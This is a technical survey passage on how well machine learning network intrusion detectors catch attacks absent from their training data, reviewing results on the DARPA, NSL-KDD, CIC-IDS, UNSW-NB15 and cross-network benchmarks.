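New attacks were harder to detect than old ones in every family, including privilege escalation, where the 1998 systems had coped with them. The 13 new attacks in that family all targeted Windows NT, and few entrants had experience with its logs, so their failure reflects missing data as much as new techniques. On Solaris, where detailed logs were available, two expert systems and one neural network anomaly detector caught all 11 escalation attacks, although the team had redesigned them to escape network monitoring.

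A companion paper, *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000), proposes a way to predict misses without running a test. An analyst lists the traces an attack leaves, then checks whether the detector reads the data that contains them and computes the features that would reveal them. If not, the detector will miss the attack. Many systems missed an attack that corrupts the table linking network addresses to machines, because they did not watch the protocol that maintains this table. Others missed a request for a full list of a domain's machines, because they ignored the service that handles such requests or did not inspect it closely enough. If the features do capture the traces, detection depends on how much the attack overlaps with normal traffic.

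This rule separates two possible causes of low recall. Retraining can help when the features reveal the attack but the decision boundary is in the wrong place. If the features omit the evidence, the attack's feature vectors look like normal traffic, and no amount of training data will help.

The false alarm figures are less reliable than the detection rates. Lippmann and colleagues warn that false alarms could be much more common in real use, because their simulated traffic was light and steady and the groups had weeks to tune their systems to it. Critics have also found artefacts in the simulated data, discussed in a later section.

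### New attack types in KDD Cup 99 and NSL-KDD

The organisers of a data mining competition turned the 1998 traffic into a dataset. According to the UCI KDD Archive's *KDD Cup 1999 Data* (1999), competitors had to build a model that could tell "bad" connections from normal ones. The training data contained 24 attack types, and the test data added 14 more, so the benchmark also tests detectors on attacks left out of training. Its successor, NSL-KDD, kept this feature.

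A low score on the NSL-KDD test set can come from its high share of hard records as well as from new attacks. Tavallaee and colleagues wanted a harder benchmark, so they trained 21 models (seven methods, each on three samples of the training data) and counted how many classified each record correctly. They over-sampled the records that many models got wrong. Records that at least six of the 21 models misclassified make up 6% of the distinct records in the original test set and 21% of the NSL-KDD test set. They applied the same procedure to the training set, but hard records were so rare there that they make up only 6% of the NSL-KDD training set.

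In *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026) tested six common methods on this benchmark, using it as a stand-in for data on the theft of computing power to mine cryptocurrency. When they split the training data randomly 70/30, with the same attack types in both parts, accuracy was between 0.996 and 0.999. On the official test set, the same models' accuracy was between 0.77 and 0.80. The best model, XGBoost, a sequence of small decision trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones, caught only 68% of the attacks.

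The false positive rate suggests that the preference for difficult records in the official test set explains part of the gap, which Chakravorty and Elsayed attribute entirely to the difference between seen and new attacks. XGBoost's accuracy of 0.999 on the random split implies that it flagged at most about 0.3% of normal records there, but it flagged 2.9% on the official test set. New attacks alone should not have caused that tenfold rise, but the preference for difficult records would, because it also applies to normal records. Their main conclusion still holds, because 4,119 of the model's roughly 4,400 errors on the official test set were missed attacks.

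The misses were concentrated in a few attack types. The table shows XGBoost's recall for some of them.

| Attack type | What the attacker does | Records in training data | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| neptune | Floods a server with connection requests | Many | 0.99 |
| satan | Scans for known weaknesses | Many | 1.00 |
| guess_passwd | Guesses login passwords | 53 | 0.00 |
| warezmaster | Plants pirated files on a server | 20 | 0.24 |
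| saint | Scans for known weaknesses | None | 0.99 |
| mscan | Scans for known weaknesses | None | 0.66 |
| apache2 | Overloads a web server | None | 0.59 |
| processtable | Uses up a machine's capacity to start programs | None | 0.32 |
| mailbomb | Floods a user with mail | None | 0.00 |
| snmpguess | Guesses a router's management password | None | 0.00 |

The model missed all 1,231 password-guessing attacks in the test set, even though the training data included that type. They account for 30% of all its missed attacks, compared with 19% for the three entirely new types with zero recall combined (mailbomb, snmpguess, and snmpgetattack, which reads data from a router). Chakravorty and Elsayed attribute the failure to the small number of training examples, which was 53, or 0.04% of the training records. Another possibility is that the guessing in the test data ran against different services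 or at a different pace, and we cannot tell from recall alone which explanation is right. The model did catch nearly all of the Saint attacks, a type it had never seen, presumably because Saint's scans look like Satan's.

An operator therefore learns little by asking a vendor which attack types the training data covered. The number and variety of examples of each type would be more informative.

### Pretrained models and very small training sets

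Pretrained models may help when training examples are missing, because they already have general knowledge and need few or no labelled flows. Severo, Quincozes and Dias (2026) tested this in *Jev-IDS* on 2,000 records from the NSL-KDD test set: 874 normal records, 826 attacks of types present in the training data, and 300 attacks of types absent from it. They wrote each record as a line of text and gave it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, a general language model from Google, and to Jev, a model released by TypeSafe AI in September 2026 that returns probabilities for fixed questions instead of writing text. Each request also described the five traffic categories and could include a few labelled examples of each.

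For comparison, Severo and colleagues trained a random forest on the same few examples and another on the full training set. They also trained an isolation forest, a type of anomaly detector, on normal records only. All the detectors used the same fixed rule to raise alerts. The rows for 5 and 40 examples are averages over three random draws of those examples.

| Detector | Labelled examples | Precision | Recall, known types | Recall, new types |
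|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 5 | 0.953 | 0.790 | 0.747 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 5 | 0.942 | 0.866 | 0.713 |
| Random forest | 5 | 0.598 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Random forest | 40 | 0.794 | 0.964 | 0.912 |
| Random forest | Full training set | 0.971 | 0.764 | 0.263 |
| Isolation forest | Normal records only | 0.974 | 0.643 | 0.573 |

High recall on new attacks means little without the false positive rate. The random forest with five examples had perfect recall because it flagged nearly everything. It raised about 764 false alarms on 874 normal records, compared with about 43 for Jev. With 40 examples, it still flagged roughly a third of normal records.

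Training on more attacks made the random forest worse at detecting new types. With the full training set, its recall on new types fell to 0.263, while the isolation forest, which was trained without any attacks, reached 0.573. Their precision and overall recall imply that both flagged a little over 2% of normal records, so the comparison is fair. The result is expected under the closed-world argument. However, the isolation forest's advantage was measured on only 300 records, and the random forest still did better on known types.

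Results by family were less encouraging for the pretrained models. On new types of remote break-in, Jev's recall ranged from 0.15 to 0.26 depending on the number of examples, and Gemini's from 0 to 0.07. Gemini did better on several other types, most clearly on probes. Jev's overall lead on new attacks was statistically significant with one or two examples per category, but not with four or eight. Those tests count the same 300 records three times, once per draw, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

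It is also hard to tell whether an attack is new to a model trained on large amounts of public text. NSL-KDD has been public since 2009, and descriptions of mail floods and password guessing are common. Training on such material may have helped Jev catch 62% of the new types with no examples, and Gemini 69%. Severo and colleagues say that their results are not direct evidence of detecting unknown attacks in working networks. Speed is another obstacle, since Jev took about a third of a second per flow and Gemini at least two seconds. Severo and colleagues suggest using such models to examine selected alerts.

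### Confidence in the wrong answer

The section on theory distinguished a detector with the wrong threshold from one that is confidently wrong. *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks* (Alalawi, 2026) measured calibration, the match between a detector's confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated detector gives each of 100 flows a 90% probability of being normal, about 90 of them should be normal. The usual summary, expected calibration error, averages the gap between confidence and accuracy.

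On records that Alalawi set aside from the NSL-KDD training data, the gap was at most 0.007 for three kinds of classifier. On the official test set, it rose to 0.17–0.21. The classifiers labelled many unfamiliar attacks as normal with high confidence, and XGBoost correctly labelled only 8% of remote break-ins. On UNSW-NB15, whose training and test sets contain the same attack families, the gap was only 0.025–0.068. Alalawi also trained a classifier to tell training records from test records, the method that Ben-David and colleagues use to estimate d. It separated the two sets about as well on both benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.87 for NSL-KDD and 0.81 for UNSW-NB15, even though the gap was much larger on NSL-KDD.

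Moving the threshold repaired much of the NSL-KDD failure. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, XGBoost's average cost per flow was 1.65 at the threshold that would be optimal if its probabilities were accurate, and 0.13 at a threshold tuned on labelled records from the test distribution. The improvement may be less useful in practice than it sounds. Because the test set contains more attacks than normal records, a cost of 0.13 is compatible with flagging as many as 30% of normal records, more than any security team could handle. Severo and colleagues found a similar pattern in their fully trained random forest, which had an AUROC of 0.96 but a recall of 0.63.

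Adjusting the probabilities with leftover training data did not help and sometimes made results worse. Adjusting them with labelled records from the test distribution did help, and 100 records were enough to reduce XGBoost's error from 0.21 to 0.05. With 5,636 labelled records, the share of remote break-ins labelled correctly rose from 8% to 55%. An operator who has such labels has already seen some of the new attacks, so this method cannot help when those attacks first appear.

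Alalawi then removed one attack family at a time from the UNSW-NB15 training data and measured how much of that family an XGBoost detector still flagged. The last column of the table shows how well a separate classifier could tell each family from normal traffic.

| Family left out | Recall when in training | Recall when left out | AUROC against normal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
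| Fuzzers | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.942 |
| Denial of service | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| Reconnaissance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| Backdoor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| Shellcode | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.998 |
| Worms | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.999 |

Detection collapsed only for fuzzing, which sends a program malformed or random input to make it fail. Fuzzing was the attack family closest to normal traffic. Distance from the other attacks did not explain the result, since the detector caught shellcode and worms even though they were slightly easier to tell from other attacks than fuzzing was. This fits the earlier point that a new family is hard to detect when its flow records look like normal traffic.

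The basic design is sound because it holds the normal traffic fixed and changes one thing at a time. But the explanation is based on the only family where detection failed, and Alalawi calls it an association, not a mechanism. The results omit the false positive rate, so a detector that flagged a large share of normal traffic could also show recall near 1 on six of the seven families. Leaving out one family may also withhold little information from the detector when the other families resemble it. Denial of service and backdoors were the hardest to tell from the remaining attacks, so the detector could learn most of what it needed to catch them from the other families. The near-perfect figures are therefore a poor guide to how well it would detect a family unlike any in the training data. In the entropy-based tests mentioned earlier, the detectors caught none of the attacks from the families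 left out.

More labels did not improve detection of fuzzing either. When Alalawi adjusted the detector's probabilities with labelled data that included fuzzing, recall at the default threshold fell from 0.40 to 0.34.

### Whole campaigns held out

Holding out attack types reveals only part of the problem, because an attack in a staged dataset is usually a burst of thousands of nearly identical flows. A random split puts some of a burst in the training data and the rest in the test data, so the detector only has to recognise the same event again. Campos tested how much this inflates published results. With a random 70/30 split of CIC-IDS2017, a random forest and a single decision tree both reached an F1 of 0.997 for telling attacks from normal traffic, similar to earlier published results.

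Campos then trained on all the attack campaigns but one and tested on the one left out. The datasets do not mark campaigns, so Campos approximated them by day or by tool. In CIC-IDS2017, five denial of service programs ran on the same day, and each counted as a separate campaign. A detector tested on Slowloris had therefore trained on the other four. This tests detectors on new tools within a known family, which is close to what an operator faces when attackers change software.

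The table shows the best result on each dataset. The corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 has repaired labels and flow records. The false positive rates are calculated from Campos's figures for recall and balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of normal flows classified correctly.

| Dataset | Best model | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
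| CIC-IDS2017 | XGBoost | 0.801 | 0.474 | 0.596 | 2.8% |
| CIC-IDS2017, corrected | XGBoost | 0.989 | 0.912 | 0.949 | 0.4% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Random forest | 0.870 | 0.686 | 0.767 | 14% |

On the original 2017 data, F1 fell from 0.997 to 0.596, and the detector missed more than half of the attack flows. On the corrected data, the same procedure gave an F1 of 0.949, so much of the apparent failure on new campaigns came from faults in the data. The corrected version keeps only attacks that succeeded, which may make detection easier, so the two results are not perfectly comparable. Still, a recall of 0.91 at a false positive rate of 0.4% is the best evidence here that a learned detector can detect attacks from new tools in a familiar family.

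The F1 overstates the 2018 result. Campos reduced the normal flows from 13.5 million to 2 million to balance the classes, so attacks make up 58% of the data. Precision is 0.87 only because the data has so few normal flows. At the share of attacks in real traffic, a detector that flags one normal flow in seven would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

The models with the shallowest trees usually did best. When Campos let the random forest's trees grow from three levels of questions to ten, recall fell from 0.686 to 0.502 on the 2018 data and from 0.888 to 0.667 on the corrected 2017 data, although precision rose both times. On the original 2017 data, however, recall rose from 0.303 to 0.382. Deeper trees can fit finer details of the training campaigns, such as an exact packet size, that may not recur in the next campaign.

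The result depends heavily on what a dataset allows a researcher to hold out. In UNSW-NB15, every attack family appears in all four campaigns, so each held-out campaign contained only familiar families from the same traffic generator, and the random forest's balanced accuracy was 99.3%. When the model also had to name the family, balanced accuracy dropped to 38.2%, and the model mistook many denial of service and shellcode flows for exploits. This confusion supports the suspicion that leaving out one UNSW-NB15 family hides little from the model.

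The detector also had trouble naming the attack family on the other datasets. On the original 2017 data, it recognised none of the infiltration flows and 0.5% of the password guessing flows. On the corrected data, it identified most infiltration but still did poorly on some web attacks, of which the dataset contains only a few dozen flows. Campos also trained specialist detectors, each for one attack type against everything else. On the 2018 data, recall for distributed denial of service rose from 0.2% with the general detector to 68.4% with the specialist, although half of the specialist's alerts were wrong. Some of that gain may come from flows that the general detector had already flagged as another attack, which would still alert an operator.

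On the 2018 data, the general detector was good at recognising cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants malicious code in a web page. This was surprising because flow records omit the text that contains the evidence. Campos suspects that the model had learned a quirk of how the team staged the attack, such as its timing, and would miss the same attack launched with another tool.

Campos finally trained on one of the two Canadian datasets and tested on the other, which changes the network as well as the attacks.

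| Trained on | Tested on | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2018 | Random forest | 0.897 | 0.683 | 0.776 | 11% |
| 2017 | 2018 | XGBoost | 0.996 | 0.235 | 0.381 | 0.1% |
| 2017 | 2018 | AdaBoost | 0.877 | 0.367 | 0.517 | 7% |
| 2018 | 2017 | Random forest | 0.538 | 0.401 | 0.459 | 9% |
| 2018 | 2017 | XGBoost | 0.256 | 0.295 | 0.274 | 21% |
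| 2018 | 2017 | AdaBoost | 0.325 | 0.633 | 0.430 | 32% |

When trained on the 2017 data and tested on the 2018 data, the random forest caught 68% of attack flows and XGBoost caught 24%. Much of this difference comes from how readily each model raised an alert, since the random forest flagged about 100 times as large a share of normal flows. Because the models were not compared at the same false positive rate, their recall does not show which learned more about attacks. The random forest's recall of 68.3% was also almost the same as the 68.6% it reached when it was trained on the 2018 network and tested on a campaign left out of training. For this model and pair of datasets, moving to another network lowered recall about as much as a new campaign within the same network did.

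In the other direction, the false positive rates matter more. XGBoost trained on the 2018 data flagged 21% of normal flows in the 2017 network, and AdaBoost, another method that combines many simple rules, flagged 32%. A change of attack tools cannot raise the false positive rate at a fixed threshold, so normal traffic, or the way the team recorded and labelled it, must have differed between the two networks.

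## Tests that combine one network's normal traffic with another network's attacks

In a held-out attack test, one team usually stages all the attacks from the same few machines. Researchers can avoid this weakness by taking the test attacks from a different network and keeping the original network's normal traffic.

Apruzzese and colleagues turned this idea into a general scheme and a software framework, XeNIDS. Their motive was partly practical, since an organisation that has recorded no attacks of its own can use the many in public datasets.

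### Splitting and recombining datasets

XeNIDS splits each dataset into normal flows and attack flows, and sorts the attack flows by type. The user picks one network's normal flows, puts 80% of them in the training set and 20% in the test set, and adds attack flows from any network to each set. Apruzzese and colleagues list ten possible combinations, which they call contexts. They ran contexts C1, C4 and two versions of C7. In the table, the home network is the one that supplies the normal traffic.

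| Context | Attacks in training | Attacks in the test | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, baseline | Home | Home, same types | Performance on familiar attacks |
| C2 | Home | Home, other types | Held-out attacks, as in the previous section |
| C4 | Home | Other networks, other types | Unknown attacks from elsewhere |
| C5 | Other networks | Home, same types | Whether borrowed attacks help at home |
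| C7, extension | Home and other networks | Same as in training | Wider coverage |
| C7, surrogation | Other networks only | Same as in training | Protection for a network with no recorded attacks |

The normal flows in training and test always come from the home network. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that the false positive rate in such a test should resemble the rate after deployment, since the normal traffic has the same source. They also advise against moving a finished detector to another network, because networks vary so much.

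### What a flow record contains besides the attack

The scheme assumes that an attack behaves the same way whichever network it targets. Even if it does, its flow records may differ, because they also depend on the network and the device that recorded them. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of one machine sending another the same 100-megabyte file under different conditions. The transfer takes 8 seconds at 100 megabits per second and 800 seconds at 1 megabit per second. If the recorder limits flows to 10 seconds, the faster transfer produces one flow, but with a 1-second limit it produces eight.

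XeNIDS first standardises the data to try to remove the effects of the network and the recorder. Apruzzese and colleagues kept only 12 features that they could obtain from every dataset: bytes and packets in each direction and in total, duration, direction, two flags for whether each address is inside the network, and a category for each port. The flags replace the addresses, and the categories replace exact port numbers with three broad ranges. They converted all durations to seconds and discarded the few flows with durations outside 0 to 150 seconds. Their guidelines also suggest capping long durations or cutting long flows into shorter ones.

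These steps can correct for units, address ranges and some timeouts, but not for bandwidth.

### Scores against unknown attacks

Apruzzese and colleagues ran every test in two settings, each with four datasets. The mixed-format setting used flow records as each dataset's creators had published them. One of its datasets was CICDDoS2019, a Canadian collection of 18 types of distributed denial of service attack. The uniform setting used records that a single tool had produced from the original packets. Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues created these records in *NetFlow Datasets for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* because the public datasets had such different features that researchers could not reliably compare detectors. The mixed-format setting has 46 attack types and the uniform setting has 36.

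For each network, Apruzzese and colleagues trained a separate random forest detector for each attack type. The table shows F1 multiplied by 100, averaged over five runs. In each cell, the left score is for the home network's own attacks (C1) and the right score is for unknown attacks (C4). "None" means the home network had no attacks of that family.

| Home network | Setting | Botnet | Denial of service | Other attacks |
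|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU-13 | Mixed | 98.1 → 80.0 | none → 38.1 | none → 49.7 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Mixed | 88.6 → 65.8 | 98.5 → 40.7 | 98.1 → 75.2 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Mixed | 90.1 → 54.9 | 99.9 → 49.4 | 96.1 → 76.1 |
| CICDDoS2019 | Mixed | none → 54.4 | 99.9 → 99.5 | none → 83.1 |
| BoT-IoT | Uniform | none → 47.8 | 99.9 → 69.0 | 92.0 → 76.8 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Uniform | 83.4 → 72.2 | 91.4 → 52.3 | 95.8 → 64.1 |
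| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Uniform | 99.9 → 68.2 | 99.1 → 81.0 | 99.2 → 63.3 |
| ToN-IoT | Uniform | none → 82.1 | 99.9 → 89.3 | 99.7 → 85.1 |

Nearly every score fell, many by 20 points or more. The CTU-13 detectors, trained only on botnets, dropped from an F1 of 98.1 to 80.0 on botnets and reached only 38.1 on denial of service. If there were no false alarms, an F1 of 38.1 would correspond to a recall of about 24%.

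Two results are much better. The CICDDoS2019 detectors kept a score of 99.5 on denial of service, although attackers in the other datasets used different tools. The ToN-IoT detectors scored 82.1 on botnets, although they were trained without any botnet traffic. That score is an average over only three botnet types, two from UNSW-NB15 and one from CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

### Reasons to read these scores cautiously

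C4 uses the same detectors and normal flows as the baseline, so the false positive rate cannot change, and the test cannot show how often the detectors would raise false alarms in a new network. The rate was below 0.001 on every dataset except BoT-IoT, where it was 0.11.

The scores for unknown attacks are optimistic because of how the detector was chosen. Apruzzese and colleagues set aside some labelled flows of each unknown attack, tried every detector on them, and reported the test score of whichever did best. They did not use these flows for training or testing, so the scores fairly measure what the best detector could do. But an operator facing a new attack would have no labelled flows for choosing a detector. Networks with more attack types also have more detectors to choose from. CICDDoS2019 had 18 and CTU-13 had five.

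It is also unclear which attacks the C4 scores cover. The text describes a test on all attacks from all datasets, including the home network's own, but the table's caption mentions only attacks from other networks. The extension results suggest that the text is right. In the mixed-format setting, the extended UNSW-NB15 system scored 97.1 on botnets, which is the equally weighted average of its two home botnets at their baseline score of 88.6 and six foreign ones at 99.9.

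If Apruzzese and colleagues averaged the C4 scores in the same way, the drop on foreign attacks was steeper than it appears in the table. Five of the eight botnet types come from CTU-13 itself. With those five at 98.1, the other three must average about 50 to give an overall score of 80.0. The CICDDoS2019 result still holds after this correction, because the six foreign types of denial of service would still average about 98.

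Apruzzese and colleagues print the formula for the false positive rate as false alarms divided by the number of attack flows instead of normal flows. This is probably a slip in the text, though the journal version repeats it. If they did calculate the rate that way over a whole dataset, a printed rate of 0.001 on ToN-IoT, where attacks make up 80% of the flows in this format, would mean the detector flagged 0.4% of normal flows.

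Apruzzese and colleagues assume that machine learning only confirms a detection, and that each flow goes to the most suitable detector. In their tests, they knew which detector that was because the attack had a label. In real traffic, a system without such labels might have to consult every detector. If 36 detectors each flagged 0.1% of normal flows, with no overlap, together they would flag 3.6%.

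Averaging across detectors can also hide false positives. The average false positive rate for BoT-IoT fell from 0.11 in the baseline to 0.01 in the extension, but the extension added 32 detectors with rates near zero to the original four. Averaging all 36 gives about 0.01 even if the original four are no better than before.

### The earlier test by Pontes and colleagues

*A new method for flow-based network intrusion detection* (Pontes, Souza and colleagues, 2019), which inspired XeNIDS, proposed an anomaly detector called the Energy-based Flow Classifier (EFC). EFC sorts feature values into bins and uses normal flows to fit a weight for each value and each pair of values. A flow's "energy" is minus the sum of the weights for its values and pairs, so an unusual combination has high energy. The detector flags any flow whose energy is above the 95th percentile for the normal training flows,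 so it should flag about 5% of normal traffic from the network it was trained on.

Pontes and colleagues trained EFC and seven common classifiers on CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on CICDDoS2019, then did the reverse. Each test set had 2,000 normal flows and 2,000 attacks. The last row of the table shows calculated results for a program that flags every flow.

| Detector | F1, 2017 to 2019 | AUROC, 2017 to 2019 | F1, 2019 to 2017 | AUROC, 2019 to 2017 |
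|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFC | 0.787 | 0.781 | 0.641 | 0.664 |
| Random forest | 0.021 | 0.867 | 0.089 | 0.623 |
| Decision tree | 0.168 | 0.525 | 0.259 | 0.476 |
| Flags everything | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.500 |

EFC had the best F1 of the eight detectors in both directions, and Pontes and colleagues think this is probably because it trains without attacks. But its F1 on the 2017 data was only 0.641. Half of the test flows were attacks, so flagging every flow would have scored 0.667. The random forest missed almost every attack in CICDDoS2019 and had an F1 of 0.021. Its AUROC of 0.867 was still higher than EFC's, so it ranked the flows fairly well but had the wrong threshold.

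Apruzzese and colleagues describe this as an earlier test of C4 and report that their own results are similar. The comparison is weak. Pontes and colleagues took the test's normal flows, as well as its attacks, from the other dataset, a design that the next section covers. They also used the 2017 Canadian data, although Apruzzese and colleagues name the 2018 data. The scores of 78% and 64% that Apruzzese and colleagues quote are for EFC. The random forest, which is the method Apruzzese and colleagues used, scored 2% and 9%.

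### Near-perfect scores with borrowed attacks

When Apruzzese and colleagues added attacks from the other networks to the training data (C7), almost all the losses disappeared. In the extension, no score was below 88.9 and most were above 98. In the surrogation, where every training attack came from another network, scores ranged from 98.6 to 99.9. At face value, these results mean that an organisation could download other people's attacks, combine them with its own normal traffic and get an excellent detector.

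This is partly because the test attacks were not new. XeNIDS trained on 80% of each attack's flows and tested on the other 20%, the same kind of random split that inflated scores in Campos's tests.

The greater worry is that all the attack flows came from one network and all the normal flows from another. Any lasting difference between the networks, such as link speed or how the recorder splits traffic into flows, then separates the classes as well as the attack does. A detector could score 99.9 by recognising flows from the attack dataset, yet miss the same attack launched on the network that supplied the normal traffic. This is shortcut learning, which a later section discusses. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, strongly advises against mixing data from different sources unless necessary.

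In the mixed-format setting, detection scores for the botnets in UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 were 88.6 and 90.1 against their own networks' normal traffic, but averaged 99.9 against CTU-13's normal traffic. This rise is suspicious because a detector that relied on differences between the datasets would also produce it, though the cause may be that CTU-13's normal users behave less like a botnet.

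Apruzzese and colleagues raised this problem themselves and looked for signs of it. In the uniform setting, detectors with UNSW-NB15's normal traffic scored 99.9 on botnet flows borrowed from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the only source of borrowed botnet traffic, and 83.4 on UNSW-NB15's own botnet flows. Detectors had also scored 99.9 on the borrowed botnet in its original network. They concluded that this botnet is easy to detect anywhere, which makes it less likely that the detector relied on artefacts. That argument is reasonable for this botnet, but it does not apply to the mixed-format scores above, where botnets became easier to detect after being moved to another network.

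For the mixed-format setting, Apruzzese and colleagues examined detectors for Rbot, a botnet in CTU-13. They trained one detector with each network's normal traffic and compared which features mattered most. Detectors that had learned Rbot's behaviour should have relied on the same features. All of them relied on the total number of bytes, but they differed on most other features, including duration, which mattered less in CTU-13 than elsewhere. The researchers concluded that they could not rule out an effect of the network or the recorder. These differences are weak evidence either way, though, because a detector also needs different features when the normal traffic is different.

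*Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) suggests a simpler check: training a model on one feature at a time to see whether any single feature separates the attacks from the background traffic. Such a feature may be an artefact, but someone who knows the attack would have to judge whether it reflects real behaviour.

C5 is the decisive check. It trains the detector on attacks from another network, then tests it on the same kind of attack in its own network. Apruzzese and colleagues could not run it because no specific attack type appeared in more than one of their datasets. They recommend that network owners infect their own machines with Rbot and check whether the detector flags it, but they could not do this themselves, and Rbot's control servers no longer exist.

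### Launching the same attack in several networks

*ConCap* (Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues, 2025), a later project whose team includes Apruzzese, came close to that check. Its tool runs an attack between isolated software containers, records the traffic and converts it into flows. Nothing else runs there, so every flow can be labelled as an attack automatically. Researchers can then combine these flows with normal traffic from any other network.

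To test whether the containers produce realistic traffic, Verkerken and colleagues ran the same ten activities between two physical computers. The number of flows matched in every case, but the number of packets often did not. In one scan, the web server sent a page in two packets between containers and in eight between physical computers. For password guessing with Patator, the packet contents matched, but the window size and the number of acknowledgements varied.

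They then trained five kinds of classifier to detect Patator's password guessing against SSH, a remote login service. The normal traffic came from corrected versions of the two Canadian datasets and from a real home network with about 50 active devices. On the home network, they launched the attack between two laptops. The table gives the range of recall over the five classifiers. The false positive rate was below 0.001 throughout.

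| Source of normal traffic | Trained on the network's own attack, tested on the container version | Trained on the container version, tested on the network's own attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.869–1.000 | 0.980–1.000 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.859–0.907 | 0.984–1.000 |
| Home network | 0.889–1.000 | above 0.999 |

The right-hand column matches C5. All five classifiers caught the attack in the home network, which a detector that had only learned to recognise traffic from the containers would have missed. For this attack, training on attack flows from another network worked, and the attack looked similar enough in both networks for the classifiers to detect it.

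The evidence is limited to one noisy attack with the program's default options. Verkerken and colleagues also used the same flow recorder throughout, which removed a source of difference present in XeNIDS's mixed-format setting. Changing a program's options can alter the records considerably. In their tests on physical machines, Patator made 3,400 flows of about 28 packets each with one setting for persistent connections and 578 flows of about 57 packets each with the other. They did not test whether a detector trained on attacks with one setting catches attacks with the other.

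New attacks were much harder to detect. Verkerken and colleagues trained the same five kinds of classifier on all the attacks in each Canadian dataset and tested them on exploits for three software flaws published in 2024, which affected a printing system, a map server and a widely used programming library. They ran the exploits under more than 320 combinations of delay, packet loss, corruption and duplication, producing 6,720 flows. Average recall was below 0.6 for every exploit, and in most cases below 0.25.

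This test is close to C4 but omits the step that picks the best detector using labelled samples of the new attack. It is therefore a better guide to what an operator would see, although its thousands of flows repeat only three exploits. Verkerken and colleagues suggest adding the generated flows to the training data, but an operator can do this only after someone has published the exploit.

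## Tests that train on one network and run on another

The tests so far used normal traffic from the same network for both training and testing. When an organisation installs a detector trained elsewhere, the attacks, the normal traffic and the recording equipment all change at once. Researchers imitate this by training on one public dataset and testing on the whole of another. This design is the closest to real deployment but the weakest for finding causes, because a low score can come from attack shift, benign shift, measurement shift or any mixture of them.

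### A mismatch in feature names

An early test of this kind used NSL-KDD and gureKDD, which follows the KDD Cup 99 specification but comes from a different network. Three kinds of model reached an F1 of about 99% when trained and tested on the same dataset. When they were trained on one and tested on the other, their F1 was at most 36% and usually below 10%. In *Cross-datasets evaluation of machine learning models for intrusion detection systems*, Al-Riyami, Lisitsa and Coenen later looked for the cause.

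Researchers trained a random forest of 5,000 trees on each of two datasets, NSL-KDD and gureKDD, tested every tree on the other dataset, and compared the features that the best and worst trees relied on. The comparison pointed to the feature that names the network service. NSL-KDD has 70 service labels and gureKDD has 24. Web traffic has one label in gureKDD and four in NSL-KDD, depending on the port. Because the labels differed, a rule about web traffic learned on one dataset could not carry over to the other.

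After gureKDD was relabelled to match NSL-KDD, a random forest trained on NSL-KDD reached an F1 of 99.6% on gureKDD. The best model trained on gureKDD, a convolutional neural network, reached 95.1% on NSL-KDD.

The new labels may not explain all of the improvement. Before the fix, the random forest had an accuracy of 96.9% and an F1 of 29.7% on gureKDD, which is possible only if attacks made up less than 4% of the test records. The scores after the fix are possible only if attacks made up about 59%. The test data therefore seems to have changed along with the labels, and a larger share of attacks raises F1 by itself. The NSL-KDD results are better evidence that the new labels helped, because the share of attacks in that dataset seems to have stayed at about 48%. The random forest's F1 on NSL-KDD rose from 4% to more than 91%, although its training data may have changed too.

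Even after the fix, the high scores came mostly from the two largest classes, normal traffic and denial of service. When the models had to classify traffic by attack family, the 300-tree random forest with the F1 of 99.6% had an F1 of 95% on denial of service, 42% on probes, 5% on privilege escalation and 0% on remote break-ins. Al-Riyami and colleagues conclude that most models learn normal traffic more robustly than intrusions. Rare classes tend to have a low F1 anyway, so the scores are not quite comparable across classes.

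### Anomaly detectors on the two Canadian datasets

Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues, some of whom later built ConCap, ran one of the first whole-network tests of anomaly detectors in *Towards Model Generalization for Intrusion Detection*. They trained four detectors on 50,000 normal flows from either CIC-IDS2017 or CSE-CIC-IDS2018, then tested them on both datasets. The detectors were an isolation forest, a one-class support vector machine (SVM), principal component analysis (PCA) and an autoencoder, which is a neural network. The one-class SVM draws a boundary around the normal training flows. PCA and the autoencoder compress each flow into fewer numbers, rebuild it, and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign of an attack.

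The table shows AUROC.

| Detector | Tested on 2017, trained on 2017 | Tested on 2017, trained on 2018 | Tested on 2018, trained on 2018 | Tested on 2018, trained on 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.937 | 0.634 | 0.849 | 0.666 |
| Isolation forest | 0.958 | 0.588 | 0.906 | 0.643 |
| Autoencoder | 0.978 | 0.575 | 0.920 | 0.643 |
| One-class SVM | 0.971 | 0.774 | 0.942 | 0.641 |

The detectors lost 30% of their AUROC on average when tested on the other dataset. The smallest loss was 18%, for the one-class SVM trained on the 2018 data, and the largest was 37%, for the autoencoder trained on the same data. All the scores stayed above 0.5, the score of random guessing, but several were close to it.

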